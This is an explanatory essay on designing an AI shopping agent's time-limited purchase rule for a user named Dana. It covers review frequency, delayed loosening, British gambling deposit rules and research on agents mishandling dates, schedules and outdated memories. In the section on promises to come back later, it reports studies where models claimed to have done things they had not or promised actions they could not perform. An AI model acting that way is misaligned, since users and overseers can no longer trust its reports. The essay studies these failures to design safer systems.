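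The researchers next tested how often to ask. They randomly assigned 1,108 users to see the question on every visit, half of visits, a quarter of visits or never, and followed them for up to 528 days. On visits without a question, HabitLab used the person's last answer. People who saw the question on a quarter of visits were about 22% less likely to leave HabitLab at any given time than people who saw it on every visit (a hazard ratio of 0.78). Asking on half of visits, or never, was not clearly different from asking every time. Kovacs and colleagues think an occasional question reminds people that the extension is there and gives them a sense of control. Answering took a median of 1.55 seconds, but many users wrote that they had uninstalled HabitLab because it asked too often.

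Asking users frequently also added little information. The researchers simulated a program that occasionally asks users for their choice and otherwise reuses their last answer. It predicted people's choices with 96.1% accuracy when it asked at most once an hour, 94.7% when it asked once a day and 92.8% once a week.

In the last study, 644 users chose a level and then chose whether HabitLab should ask again on the next visit or in an hour, a day or a week. They most often chose no intervention for now and to be asked again on the next visit. This suggests they had not simply given up, since they could have put off the question for a week. But users who had settled into choosing no intervention seldom went back to a harder level.

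Kovacs and colleagues suggest that these users wanted to enjoy the site now without admitting that they had abandoned their goal. Present bias would explain why they wanted to enjoy the site now, and asking for another question let them avoid giving up the goal explicitly. The researchers also suggest that some people may have installed HabitLab to meet a deadline and had less reason to use it afterwards. Others may have lost motivation, or found that the interventions had stopped working and become a distraction. Some may have liked the question as a reminder, although it had no measurable effect on how long they stayed. Researchers can't tell from the records which of these explanations are correct. The difference matters for judging the result, because a person whose priorities have changed is right to turn the interventions off.

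For Dana, the timing of the question matters most. HabitLab asked people just after they had opened a tempting site, which is like asking Dana about her rule at 11 p.m. Their drift towards choosing no intervention is strong evidence against holding reviews then, but much weaker evidence against holding them at noon. The question also offered only four levels of strength, whereas Dana can fix a fault in her rule by adding a clause, without weakening the rest.

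### How long advance wishes last

Reviews are worthwhile only if people's considered wishes change. Medicine has the most evidence on this, and its findings appear to conflict. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) covers 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Changes in health, mood and understanding of the illness seemed to cause this. In one study, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home.

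Among the 15 best studies, the share of patients who changed their answers was about seven percentage points higher for each extra round of questions. Some of this increase is expected, because a patient who answers seven times has more chances to give a different answer than one who answers twice.

By contrast, a large Dutch study, *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (Van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018), found that preferences were mostly stable. The researchers sent questionnaires every 18 months for six years to people who held advance directives, starting with more than 5,700. Among those who had recently been through an event such as an illness or a death in the family, about 97% said their preferences had stayed the same or grown stronger. In each 18-month period, between 6% and 10% of those who could alter their directive did so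 or wrote a new one.

The studies covered different people. The Dutch respondents belonged to associations with firm views on the end of life, and nearly all lived at home, whereas Murali's team looked only at the seriously ill. The studies also used different methods, which may matter as much. Van Wijmen's team asked people whether their views had changed, while the studies in the later review compared what patients said on different occasions. Sharman's experiments showed that people who change their minds often remember the new choice as the original one, so asking them about change probably misses some of it.

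A review should cover both Dana's reason for her rule and details such as the price limit, since the reason may not outlast the details. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. At least 80% gave steady ratings to each of five broad priorities, such as comfort and independence, but only 61% did so for living longer. This might suggest that Dana's reason will last longer than the details, but Murali and colleagues found broad goals no more stable than specific preferences.

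The agent should ask Dana again for her reason and compare it with the dated purpose record, because she may sincerely give the wrong answer if asked "Have you changed your mind?" It should also be slow to act on one changed answer, because if she wants a looser rule on Saturday after a bad week, she may not want it on Monday.

### Questions that people stop reading

People can also answer a question without considering it. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) summarises research on security warnings, most of which finds that users dismiss them more often than they should. Some researchers blame habituation, where people respond less to a notice after seeing it many times. Others think users dismiss the warnings because they misunderstand them.

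People also seem to habituate to approval requests from AI agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of whole plans. Most single actions are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the company also had an outside firm run an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command in place of a routine request. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is consistent with habituation, though the testers weren't risking their own work and Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most requests with an automatic check.

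*"Shhh...be Quiet!" Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome* (2021) reports that 74% of permission prompts in Google's Chrome browser are requests to send notifications. Users refuse or ignore most of these, granting only 10% on desktop computers and 21% on Android phones. In the paper's experiments, a less obtrusive prompt reduced unnecessary responses by up to 30%. The low acceptance rates are poor evidence of fatigue, because many people don't want notifications.

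If Dana answers out of habit and the quickest answer keeps the rule, an outdated rule will survive one review after another; if the quickest answer ends it, she could lose a useful rule while clearing her messages. Reviews should therefore be rare, and at each one Dana should decide on the whole rule, as with the programming agent's plans, instead of granting a stream of small permissions.

### How often to hold a review

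Let c be the cost of one review, λ the chance each week that the rule goes out of date, and h the harm an outdated rule does each week. If the agent holds a review every T weeks, the reviews cost c/T a week.

The chance that the rule goes out of date between two reviews is about λT. On average this happens halfway through the interval, so the outdated rule does harm for T/2 weeks before the next review. The expected harm is λT × hT/2 per interval, or λhT/2 a week. The total weekly cost is

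c/T + λhT/2

A longer interval makes the first part smaller and the second part larger. Their sum is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2c/(λh))

Suppose a review takes time worth £3 to Dana and her rule goes out of date once a year on average, so λ is 1/52. An outdated rule costs her £4 a week, for example by blocking one good £100 order every five weeks. The best interval is √(2 × 3 × 52/4) = √78, or about 9 weeks.

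This ignores the risk that a review will lead Dana to weaken a rule she still needs. Dropping a useful rule for a month costs her £80. If about one review in nine ended that way, the risk would add £9 to the cost of each review. With c at £12, the best interval is about 18 weeks. The table gives the approximate combined weekly cost of reviews and outdated rules.

| Weeks between reviews | If a review costs £3 | If a review costs £12 |
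|---|---|---|
| 1 | £3.04 | £12.04 |
| 4 | £0.90 | £3.15 |
| 9 | £0.68 | £1.68 |
| 13 | £0.73 | £1.42 |
| 18 | £0.86 | £1.36 |
| 26 | £1.12 | £1.46 |

Weekly reviews are by far the worst choice in both columns. Reviewing every 13 weeks is within 8% of the minimum in both, so Dana doesn't need to know how risky her reviews are. It also suits her six-month terms, with one review halfway through and another at the renewal date.

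The formula belongs to a family of models engineers use for machines whose failures stay hidden until someone inspects them. Baker (1990), in *How Often Should a Machine be Inspected?*, uses the example of a machine that earns $1,000 a day, has a 1% chance of failing each day, and costs $100 to inspect and $5,000 to repair. The most profitable inspection interval is 4.66 days, which yields $906 a day after costs. Inspecting every day yields $845, and inspecting every ten days yields $894. If the risk of failure doubles, the best interval falls only to 3.41 days.

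Leung (2005), in *Further Approximate Optimum Inspection Intervals*, sets out the exact condition and several approximations to it. If mending costs nothing, the best interval satisfies

(1 + λT)e^(−λT) = 1 − λc/h

For Dana, this gives 9.4 weeks instead of 9, and 20 weeks instead of 18. The short formula gives slightly low results because it doesn't account for the fact that a rule that is already out of date can't go out of date again before the next review.

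Some rules go out of date gradually, as when inflation erodes a £50 limit. *Optimal price setting with observation and menu costs* (Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello, 2010) studies a firm that must pay to find out whether its prices are still right. If that is the only cost, the firm should review at equal intervals, which grow with the square root of the cost. If changing a price is costly too, the firm should leave a small error alone but review sooner, since the error may soon be worth correcting. Similarly, if Dana's limit seems slightly too strict, she can keep it for now and bring her next review forward.

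These models assume a constant risk of failure. The inspection models also assume that a fault stays hidden until the next inspection, which always finds it. Dana's rule doesn't fit any of these assumptions perfectly. She will know the dates of some changes in advance, such as a new job, and can schedule reviews for them, and an agent might notice others. She will also notice when an overly strict rule refuses good orders, and can complain without waiting for a review. The £4 should therefore cover only harm that she would overlook without a review, such as a string of £45 orders that the rule allows and she later returns.

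The least certain figure is how often a rule like hers goes out of date. If that happened as rarely as the Dutch respondents changed their directives, which roughly one in twenty did each year, the £3 review would be due every 40 weeks. A wrong estimate of the risk has a reduced effect because the formula takes its square root, so an estimate four times too high only halves the interval.

### What a good review contains

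Dana's first quarterly review after her January renewal falls on 17 April. The agent should hold it around noon on a day when she has time, but not right after a refusal or right before a sale. If she is in Tokyo that week, the agent should wait until she is home and rested.

The agent first asks why she has the rule. Only then does it show her the record from November, so that the old answer doesn't prompt the new one. It also shows her saved night-time arguments and what the rule has done since the last review:

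| Since 16 January | Number |
|---|---|
| Orders that fell under the rule | 24 |
| Refused, and she no longer wanted the item next day | 16 |
| Refused, and she still wanted it next day | 4 |
| Allowed as an exception, and she kept the item | 2 |
| Allowed as an exception, and she returned it | 2 |

Three of the four good orders that the agent refused were for Dana's monthly contact lenses. From the history, she can see that a clause for repeat orders of the same lenses would prevent most of these refusals. Without it, she might remember only that the rule keeps getting in her way and raise the limit to £100.

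The options to keep, change or end the rule should be equally easy to find and take the same number of taps, and the agent should not preselect any of them. The review is meant to find out which rule Dana wants, and with a default, the agent couldn't tell whether she had decided on that option or accepted it out of habit. If she doesn't answer, the rule continues until its expiry date.

The review should ask Dana about the coming months, with a question such as "Which rule do you want until July?" Present bias has less influence on her answer when every payoff is in the future. Kovacs and colleagues similarly propose asking people which level of difficulty they will want in future, rather than on this visit, though they didn't test the idea.

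The list of refused orders is also a list of things she once wanted, so it should have no pictures or links to buy. Britain's Gambling Commission has a similar concern about its reminders. Williams explains that they are not meant to draw back customers who are taking a break from gambling, and that a company can wait until these customers next log in to show them the reminder.

### Tightening at once, loosening after a delay

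Between reviews, the agent can tighten the rule as soon as Dana asks. It should loosen the rule only after a delay, because she may be asking so she can buy something that night.

Suppose she asks the agent at 11 p.m. to raise her limit so she can order a coat. The coat would bring enjoyment worth 10 and a later cost worth 14, so she would regret buying it. Another coat would bring enjoyment worth 20 at the same later cost. Her β is still 0.6.

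| Coat | If the change takes effect now | If it takes effect in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Regretted (enjoyment 10, cost 14) | 10 − 0.6 × 14 = +1.6, so she asks for it | 0.6 × (10 − 14) = −2.4, so she doesn't |
| Justified (enjoyment 20, cost 14) | 20 − 0.6 × 14 = +11.6, so she asks for it | 0.6 × (20 − 14) = +3.6, so she still asks |

The delay reverses her choice only for purchases whose enjoyment is worth between 8.4 and 14, which are the ones she would make at night and regret. It postpones the justified purchase but doesn't stop it. This works only for purchases that can wait a day, so urgent needs, such as a taxi home, still require the exceptions she wrote at setup.

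However, the temptation can return when the delay ends. Dana loses nothing by asking, so she might request the change just in case. Twenty-four hours later it is 11 p.m. again, the regretted coat is again worth +1.6 to her, and she goes ahead. The agent should therefore ask her to confirm the change at the first noon after the 24 hours end. At noon, a purchase planned for the night is still in the future, so she would turn the coat down.

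An immediate tightening can be a mistake too. After returning another parcel, Dana might cut her limit to £10 in annoyance and then have to wait to restore it. The agent can let her go back to the previous rule, but no looser, until 10 p.m. on the same day. After that, the new limit should hold, because she may have lowered it that afternoon to prepare for a difficult evening.

### Britain's rules on deposit limits

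British gambling companies now have to work this way. The rules appear in full in the Gambling Commission's *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards*. Since 31 October 2025, online companies have had to:

- prompt new customers to set a financial limit when they register or make their first deposit;
- put any reduction in a limit into effect immediately, unless a technical failure prevents it;
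- delay any increase for at least 24 hours, and then apply it only if the customer confirms the request;
- prompt active customers at least every six months to review their account and transactions, and let them ask for more frequent reminders.

Customers can decline to set a limit, but they must actively choose to do so and confirm their choice. At least once a year, companies must ask customers without a limit to reconsider.

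Further rules define a deposit limit. Some companies had been offering limits on net deposits, which subtract withdrawals, so a customer could take out £50 and pay it in again without using up any of the limit. Companies must now offer a limit on gross deposits, the total paid in, and may use the term "deposit limit" only for this type. The Gambling Commission moved the deadline for these changes from 30 June to 30 September 2026.

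The confirmation step protects a customer who asks for an increase in a bad moment and then forgets about it. Without this step, the higher limit would take effect automatically the next day. But a customer who asks at 11 p.m. can confirm at 11 p.m. the following night, so the rules don't guarantee that anyone confirms at a calmer hour.

The Gambling Commission's *Autumn 2023 consultation* addresses a loophole some respondents pointed out. A customer with a daily limit could add a new limit for a different period and so get an immediate increase. The Commission treats removing a limit, or replacing it with one that allows more, as an increase. The most restrictive limit continues to apply until the wait is over.

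Dana could get round her rule in many more ways. She could leave the £50 limit alone but start the blocked hours at midnight, add an exception, raise her allowance, or rewrite her purpose record so that the agent reads the rule more narrowly. The agent should replay her past orders under the old and new versions, because checking whether a number has gone up would miss some of these changes. If the new version would allow anything that the old one refused, the change has to wait.

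Some changes loosen one part of the rule and tighten another. If Dana lowers her limit to £30 but moves the start of the blocked hours to midnight, the lower limit can apply tonight while the later start waits for confirmation. During the wait, the agent refuses anything that either version forbids.

### A day or a week

Some respondents wanted the Gambling Commission to require a wait of more than 24 hours. It replied that a day gives people enough time to reflect, and that a much longer wait might lead them to avoid setting limits or remove them altogether. In the phone study by Allcott and colleagues, changes to time limits also took effect the next day, and most people kept limits that constrained them. This result is consistent with the Commission's view, although neither source compares one day with a longer wait.

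Beeminder, a service that charges people money when they fall behind on goals they have set, imposes a week's delay on making a goal easier, taking a break, quitting or lowering the stakes. Beeminder's *What is the akrasia horizon?* explains this delay, which is named after the Greek word for acting against one's own better judgement. The company bases the figure on a study of online grocery shopping, in which people bought more ice cream and fewer vegetables for delivery the next day than for delivery the next week. It also admits to "raw guesswork" and says a week is easy to remember.

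The grocery study gives Dana reason to doubt a 24-hour wait, which won't remove all of her present bias if tomorrow still feels partly like "now". But a longer wait costs more when she has a good reason to loosen the rule. If she has started working night shifts, the rule costs her £160 a month on the earlier figures, so waiting a week instead of a day costs about £32 more. Ending a useful rule by mistake costs £80 if she takes a month to restore it. If half of her requests to end the rule are sound, the extra six days are worthwhile only if they would stop at least two in five of the mistaken requests that a one-day wait would let through.

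That seems a lot to expect on an ordinary night, so a one-day delay, followed by confirmation at noon, is a reasonable starting point. A weekend-long sale is different because the temptation will still be there after a day. Dana can decide at setup that no loosening takes effect until a current sale has ended. She could also choose a one-week delay for every request if her history shows that she often confirms changes and then reverses them.

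People can plan around any fixed delay. A Beeminder user who is more than a week ahead on a goal can schedule a break and stop immediately, because the break begins before the lead runs out. The company treats this as a reward for getting ahead. Dana could do something similar by requesting a looser rule and using a saved exception while she waits. This would do little harm, since she never has more than two exceptions. She could do more harm by requesting a higher limit every day, so that a request was always ready to confirm. The agent should cancel any request she doesn't confirm at the appointed noon, and a new request should restart the wait.

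## Testing the setting before it takes effect

Dana has made every choice her setting needs, but her answers are scattered through a long conversation. Before the rule starts on 3 November, the agent should collect them in a record she can read in a couple of minutes. The last column shows which work goes to ordinary software and which to the language model.

| Part | Dana's choice | Applied by |
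|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action | Any purchase above £50, including delivery | Software |
| Trigger | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., local time | Software |
| Purpose | "I choose badly when I'm tired, and sorting out refunds eats up my weekend." | Model |
| Examples | Refuse a jacket found at 11 p.m.; allow a train ticket chosen at lunchtime | Model |
| Doubtful orders | Hold until 7 a.m.; if one can't wait, go by the purpose, using only facts known before 10 p.m. | Model decides, software holds the order |
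| Escape clauses | Last train home cancelled; heating failure confirmed by landlord; mother's illness confirmed by brother | Software fetches the evidence, model reads it |
| Regular bills | Pay on the due date | Software |
| Allowance | One exception on the 1st and one on the 16th, at most two saved, each after a 20-minute wait | Software |
| Emergency purchases | A ride home, a room for the night, medicine or a locksmith, each with a price limit | Model recognises the purchase, software applies the limit |
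| Expiry date | Noon on 16 January, then six-month terms | Software |
| Reviews | At noon, halfway through each six-month term | Software |
| Changes | Tightening at once; loosening after 24 hours and a confirmation at the next noon | Software |

Code can check whether it is after 10 p.m., whether an order exceeds £50 and whether Dana has an exception left. Deciding whether a purchase counts as a ride home takes judgement, so the model does that. The model should not be able to change anything the code has worked out. For example, it may classify a taxi as a ride home, but it can't raise the price limit.

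It also helps to give the model one narrow question at a time. *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (2026) describes a system in which a model first picks out the relevant facts from a long list of updates, and a separate step then chooses among them. Splitting the work this way raised accuracy on simple questions by an average of 10.8 percentage points compared with doing everything at once. The choice of method for the second step made a difference of only about 2 points. Dana's software should therefore ask the model "Is this a ride home?" rather than "Should I allow this?"

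### Why a date in a prompt is unreliable

If the expiry date appears only in the prompt, the model has to find out today's date, compare the two and act on the result. It has no internal clock. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out that a language model observes pieces of text, not elapsed time.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* that agents often check the date but fail to apply it. In one task, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, and the agent keeps the booking and some notes on how to prepare. On 5 June the user returns and asks how to plan the evening. Five models handled requests like this 30 and 120 days after the event, with a clock tool available. Even after checking the clock, they treated the event as still to come in 42 of 92 answers.

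The models usually knew better. Four of them display their reasoning, and in 342 of 346 answers that reasoning noted that the date had passed. In 116 of the 346, the model noted this and still told the user to prepare. Su and colleagues then tried giving the models more help:

| Help given | Event treated as upcoming, without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Today's date in the request | 71 of 118 | 28 of 118 |
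| A clock reading supplied in advance | 73 of 124 | 32 of 124 |
| A note stating that the event's date has passed | 73 of 123 | 0 of 123 |

The tasks were invented and in Chinese, and error rates varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made no such error in 21 answers after checking the clock, while the older DeepSeek-V4-Flash made it in 20 of 24. When models were given the clock reading, errors rose from 18 of 93 answers after a 30-day gap to 30 of 93 after a 120-day gap, which matters for a rule with six-month terms.

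Dana's software should therefore compare the dates itself and remove an expired rule from the prompt. If the model needs to know what happened, the software can add a note. The wording needs care, because about half of the answers that followed the "has passed" note suggested that the appointment had taken place, which nobody had recorded. A safe note would be "The rule ended at noon on 16 January. Dana has not answered the renewal question."

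Models are also unreliable at acting on a plan when the time comes. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) had eight models carry on with an activity through a simulated week while watching for the moment to do other tasks. The best result, from a GPT-5.4 agent, was 65.1% on a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken actions. *TriggerBench* (2026) found that, in very long conversations, models could nearly always recall an intention when asked but were much worse at acting on it unprompted.

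Newer models still have trouble with timing. *Words to World* (2026) tests agents on controlling devices. Anthropic's Opus 5 met every timing requirement in 10 of 15 tasks, and OpenAI's Astra and Sol did so in 8. The agents often scheduled an action but failed to get the device into the required state on time. A scheduler should therefore start Dana's reviews, and the software should check afterwards that the question reached her.

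### Promises to come back later

If Dana says, "Ask me about this again in April," the agent may agree and then do nothing. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, measured how often this happens. They wrote or collected 293 requests, such as to send a reminder, call back or remember a fact for next time. Models answered them in five setups: with no tools, with basic tools such as a clock, and with basic tools plus either a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass work to people.

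A response failed if the model promised something it had no means of doing, claimed to have done something it hadn't, or promised something it could do but didn't call the tool needed to do it. With no tools, four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of responses. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%, and its rate was low mostly because it said openly what it couldn't do. With a scheduler, the failure rates were about 15% and 3%, respectively.

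The automatic checker sometimes counted an honest reply as a failure. Allowing for every such mistake, the open models' rate without tools would still be at least 31.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol was also the judge, so it marked its own answers. Tang and colleagues tried three remedies on the open models, with these changes in percentage points:

| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Refusals of feasible requests, with a scheduler |
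|---|---|---|---|
| State what the agent can do between messages | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instruct it to call the tool or admit that it can't help | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and rewrite the failures | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

None of these remedies reliably made a model use the scheduler it had. Dana's software should avoid the problem by creating the calendar entries itself when she saves the setting. To test this, she or the developer should check that the scheduler has an entry at noon on the right day. Confirming that the agent called the scheduler isn't enough, because it may have entered the wrong date.

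### Rules that interact

Once dates and counts are handled, the model still has to work out how Dana's clauses fit together. *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 96 invented scenarios, each depending on five rules that the model had to find among 200. The rules began as simple if-then statements from contracts, how-to guides, government reports and books. Over five rounds, the researchers made them more complex, for example by adding conditions, exceptions, conflicts and priorities.

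Among the eleven models tested, the highest score out of 100 was 53.83, by GPT-5.5, when all five rules came from the same type of source, and 50.27, by Claude Opus 4.6, when they came from different types. Exceptions were the hardest feature. Models correctly applied 34.6% of the rules that had them, compared with 42.7% for the easiest feature. The number of steps made a larger difference, with average scores falling from 68.1 for two-step problems to 40.0 for three steps and 31.2 for four.

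Dana's setting is much easier because it has about a dozen parts, and most orders involve only one or two of them. When Yu and colleagues gave one model, MiniMax-M2.7, only the five rules it needed, its score rose from 25.4 to 40.5. They also turned off the models' reasoning or kept it low where they could, and Dana's agent doesn't need that restriction.

The results suggest that the cases to test hardest are those that depend on several conditions at once. If someone follows Dana from the station after she has used her last exception, the agent must determine that the train clause doesn't apply, that her allowance is used up and that a taxi is on the emergency list. The software can check the first two conditions, so the model has to check only the third. Dana can also make each clause self-contained, with no exceptions to exceptions.

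### Facts that go out of date

A setting that is right in November can be wrong by spring, and Dana may never say so directly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice such changes, using 400 scenarios. In each, a later statement undermines an earlier one without contradicting it outright, within a conversation history of up to 150,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process).

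The conflicts are of two kinds. In the first, both statements concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. In the second, a change in one fact undermines another, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. For Dana, a remark about broadband in her new flat would change which station the train clause refers to. A remark about her first week of night shifts would undermine her reason for the rule, even if she didn't mention shopping.

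Chao and colleagues asked three questions about each scenario. The best model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% correctly overall:

| Question | Example | Same fact | Different fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks directly about the old fact | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Takes the old fact for granted | Plan maintenance for the bike the user rides daily | 30% | 14% |
| Mentions neither fact | Suggest a way to commute this week | 71% | 55% |

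GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%, and five existing memory systems built on an older model, GPT-4o-mini, scored between 5.1% and 17.8%. The team's prototype, also built on GPT-4o-mini, scored 68.0%. It selects which stored memories to retire when new information arrives, so it doesn't have to sort them out while answering.

A newer model with an extra check has done better. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, gave Claude Sonnet 5 excerpts retrieved from each history, and it scored 39.5%. The score rose to 73.6% when a second stage checked its draft answers against facts that had changed and corrected the answers. It reached 87.9% only when the checker received all three questions about a scenario together, which couldn't happen with a real assistant. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Chao and colleagues, whose models mostly received the whole history.

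The check also rewrote about 80% of replies that needed no correction, mostly to add a question for the user. A version that only made corrections rewrote 3% of them and still scored 72.3%.

### Recording what each clause depends on

One outdated fact can make others doubtful. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe a system that links each memory to the ones that depend on it. If a hotel sells out, the system flags the recommendation that relied on the hotel's availability for checking, but leaves alone a similar memory that didn't rely on it. The system answered 99% of 300 questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative.

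The researchers supplied the links, and following them made no statistically significant difference to the answers. The system made 3 errors with this step and 11 without it. Checking questions for outdated assumptions helped much more.

Systems that have to work out such links themselves do worse. The memory systems in *MemDerive* (2026) updated 82.4% of answers when a new record stated the change, but 41.1% when they had to infer it. Accuracy also falls with distance from the change. In *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026), one of the stronger methods scored 79.2 out of 100 at identifying memories one step away and 61.7 at three or more steps.

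During setup, Dana can note which facts each part of the setting relies on. The train clause relies on her home station, the heating clause relies on her landlord's number, and her purpose for the setting relies on her being tired after 10 p.m. If her address changes, the software can then flag the train clause without having to infer the connection.

When a fact changes, the next review should happen sooner, but the rule should stay in force. At 11 p.m. Dana could say that she has started night shifts, and an agent that does well on STALE would quickly conclude that her reason for the rule no longer held. But Dana might be lying to get around the rule, whereas the users in STALE have no motive to give a false update.

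When Dana does change a part, the software should remove the old version from the prompt and keep it in a separate history. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models four statements for each of 74 questions, including the latest answer and some irrelevant statements, and told them that later statements replaced earlier ones. Both models answered every question correctly. When an outdated answer replaced one of the irrelevant statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 and 87.8% for Qwen3. The outdated answers often matched common knowledge and the new ones contradicted it, so the effect may be smaller for a price limit.

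Code can keep outdated values out of prompts. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, tested a store that allows only one current value for each named field. None of its 1,200 prompts contained an outdated value, compared with 70.3% when the store ignored the field names. The difficult part was matching remarks in ordinary conversation to the right field. Dana's setting largely avoids this problem because she edits named fields such as "price limit".

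The software should also load the whole setting whenever it applies. In *DyadMem* (2026), 20 models answered between 78.7% and 96.3% of questions correctly when they received the right memories. When they had to store and find the memories themselves, open models averaged 47.7% and proprietary models averaged 57.4%.

### Twenty test cases

These scores come from other tasks and mostly from other models, so Dana should test her own rule on her own agent:

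1. **Write about 20 cases.** Each gives a time, a purchase and what the agent would know. At least half should be situations that Dana didn't raise, and none should be a case that helped her write a clause, or the test will show only that the clauses fit their own examples.
2. **Record Dana's answers.** At noon, before she sees any of the agent's decisions, she marks each case "allow", "refuse" or "hold until morning".
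3. **Run the agent.** With real purchases switched off and the clock set to the time in the case, it decides each case five times without the purpose record and five times with it. Every run starts a new conversation.
4. **Compare the decisions with Dana's answers.**

Each case needs repeated runs because a model can give different answers to the same case. When Su and colleagues repeated 48 of their tasks, the result stayed the same in only 35. Five runs will catch frequent errors but miss many others. An agent that is wrong one time in five still has a 33% chance of getting all five runs right. With 20 runs the chance is about 1%, so Dana should use 20 for cases where a mistake would be serious, such as a taxi home.

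A few test cases should include pressure from the user in the moment. She might say she has napped, or write, "Now that my limit is £100, order the coat." Gemini 3.1 Pro scored low on questions based on an outdated fact, which is a reason to test false assumptions like the £100 limit.

The software needs its own tests with a simulated clock. They should cover orders at 9:59 p.m. and 10 p.m., a night in Tokyo, a request for a third exception when only two are available, and noon on 16 January. If Dana asks for a looser rule at 11 p.m. on Monday, the rule should not change until she confirms the request at noon on Wednesday.

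The table gives invented results for Dana's 20 cases, before and after she adds two clauses.

| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Settled by the text: always matches Dana's answer, even without the purpose record | 9 | 15 |
| Settled only by the purpose record: always matches once the agent has it | 5 | 1 |
| Left open: decisions vary even with the record | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong every time | 2 | 2 |

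The purpose record initially settled five cases. Three were purchases Dana had chosen earlier: a train ticket, a textbook and some curtains. The other two were three £40 jumpers ordered separately and two £30 orders placed on the same night. The agent couldn't decide consistently about a £12-a-month subscription, a hotel booking that Dana had narrowed to two choices at lunchtime, a £60 repayment to a friend, or a £55 thermometer when she had a fever. It always allowed a £40 deposit on a £400 sofa, though she would refuse it, and always refused a midnight vet's bill for her brother's dog, though she would pay it.

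She adds these clauses:

"If I chose something and told you about it before 10 p.m., you can buy it at any hour."

"Count the full price of anything I commit to, and add together all my orders from the same night."

The agent can now decide the five cases that had needed the purpose record, plus the subscription and the sofa, from the text alone. The first clause also helps it apply Dana's purpose to the hotel case, so it now allows either of the two hotels she had chosen between. But it now always refuses a £6 box of light bulbs after a £48 order, which Dana would allow, because the two purchases total £54. After any change, the agent should therefore rerun all 20 cases, including those it used to get right.

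Dana decides that the light bulbs can wait until morning. She adds vets to her emergency list, specifies that it covers thermometers, and states that repaying a friend isn't a purchase. She used these cases to revise the setting, so she needs a few new ones for a final check. Even if the agent handled 20 out of 20 randomly chosen new cases correctly, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

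She should keep the cases so the agent can rerun them after each update to its model and tell her at noon if any decision has changed.

### Which part to repair

| Test result | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Right only with the purpose record | The text is silent or too literal | Add a clause if the case is common or serious |
| Decisions vary even with the record | A vague word, or two reasons that conflict | Define the word, or rank the reasons |
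| Always refuses a good purchase | A missing exception | Add an exception clause or an emergency purchase |
| Always allows a bad purchase | The forbidden action is too narrow | Reword the forbidden action |
| Right until Dana argues | Too much leeway | Limit which facts can justify leaving the wording |
| Wrong date, total or number of exceptions | A software fault | Fix the code and leave the wording alone |
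| Dana keeps changing her own answer | She hasn't decided what she wants | Return to the purpose before adding clauses |

Adding a clause is the wrong way to fix several of these faults. If the agent gives in when Dana says she has napped, a clause about naps would only lead her to find another argument.

### Signs of failure in use

Once the rule is running, Dana's use of exceptions can show where the rule fits badly. If she uses her full allowance every month and keeps what she buys, the setting probably lacks a clause. If she returns most of it, the allowance is too generous. She expected to use the train escape clause about once a year, so four successful claims in a month could mean that the trains ran badly or that the required evidence is too easy to produce.

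Repeated requests to loosen the rule are harder to interpret. If Dana asks at 11 p.m. and drops the request at noon the next day, the delay is working. If she confirms changes and reverses them a week later, the delay may be too short. If she confirms changes and keeps them, that suggests the original limit was wrong.

If Dana doesn't answer a review, the software should first check that the question reached her, then try another day or channel. If she still doesn't reply, nobody knows whether she wants the rule, but it will end after two automatic renewals.

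If she deletes the setting, she has obviously abandoned it, but she may instead start using a shop's own app at night. The agent would then see fewer requests and no complaints, just as it would if the rule had worked.

A low number of overrides (exceptions used and loosenings confirmed) therefore doesn't show that a setting is successful. The table gives four invented months. In each, Dana wants to make her usual eight purchases, and she would regret and return six of them.

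| What is happening | Orders refused | Overrides | Purchases returned | Good purchases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule works | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The limit is too high to affect her | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| She shops through another app | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| She has stopped asking for anything at night | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The working rule has the most overrides of the four. To tell these months apart, Dana has to look at what she wanted from the rule, which was to buy fewer things and keep what she bought. At each review, she can count the night-time purchases on her bank statement, note how many she returned, and list anything she went without. She can give the agent only the totals, so it doesn't need access to her bank account.

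She should also decide at setup which signs will trigger an early review, such as three night-time requests in one month to loosen the rule. The software can count these requests, and the rule should stay unchanged until she completes the review at noon.
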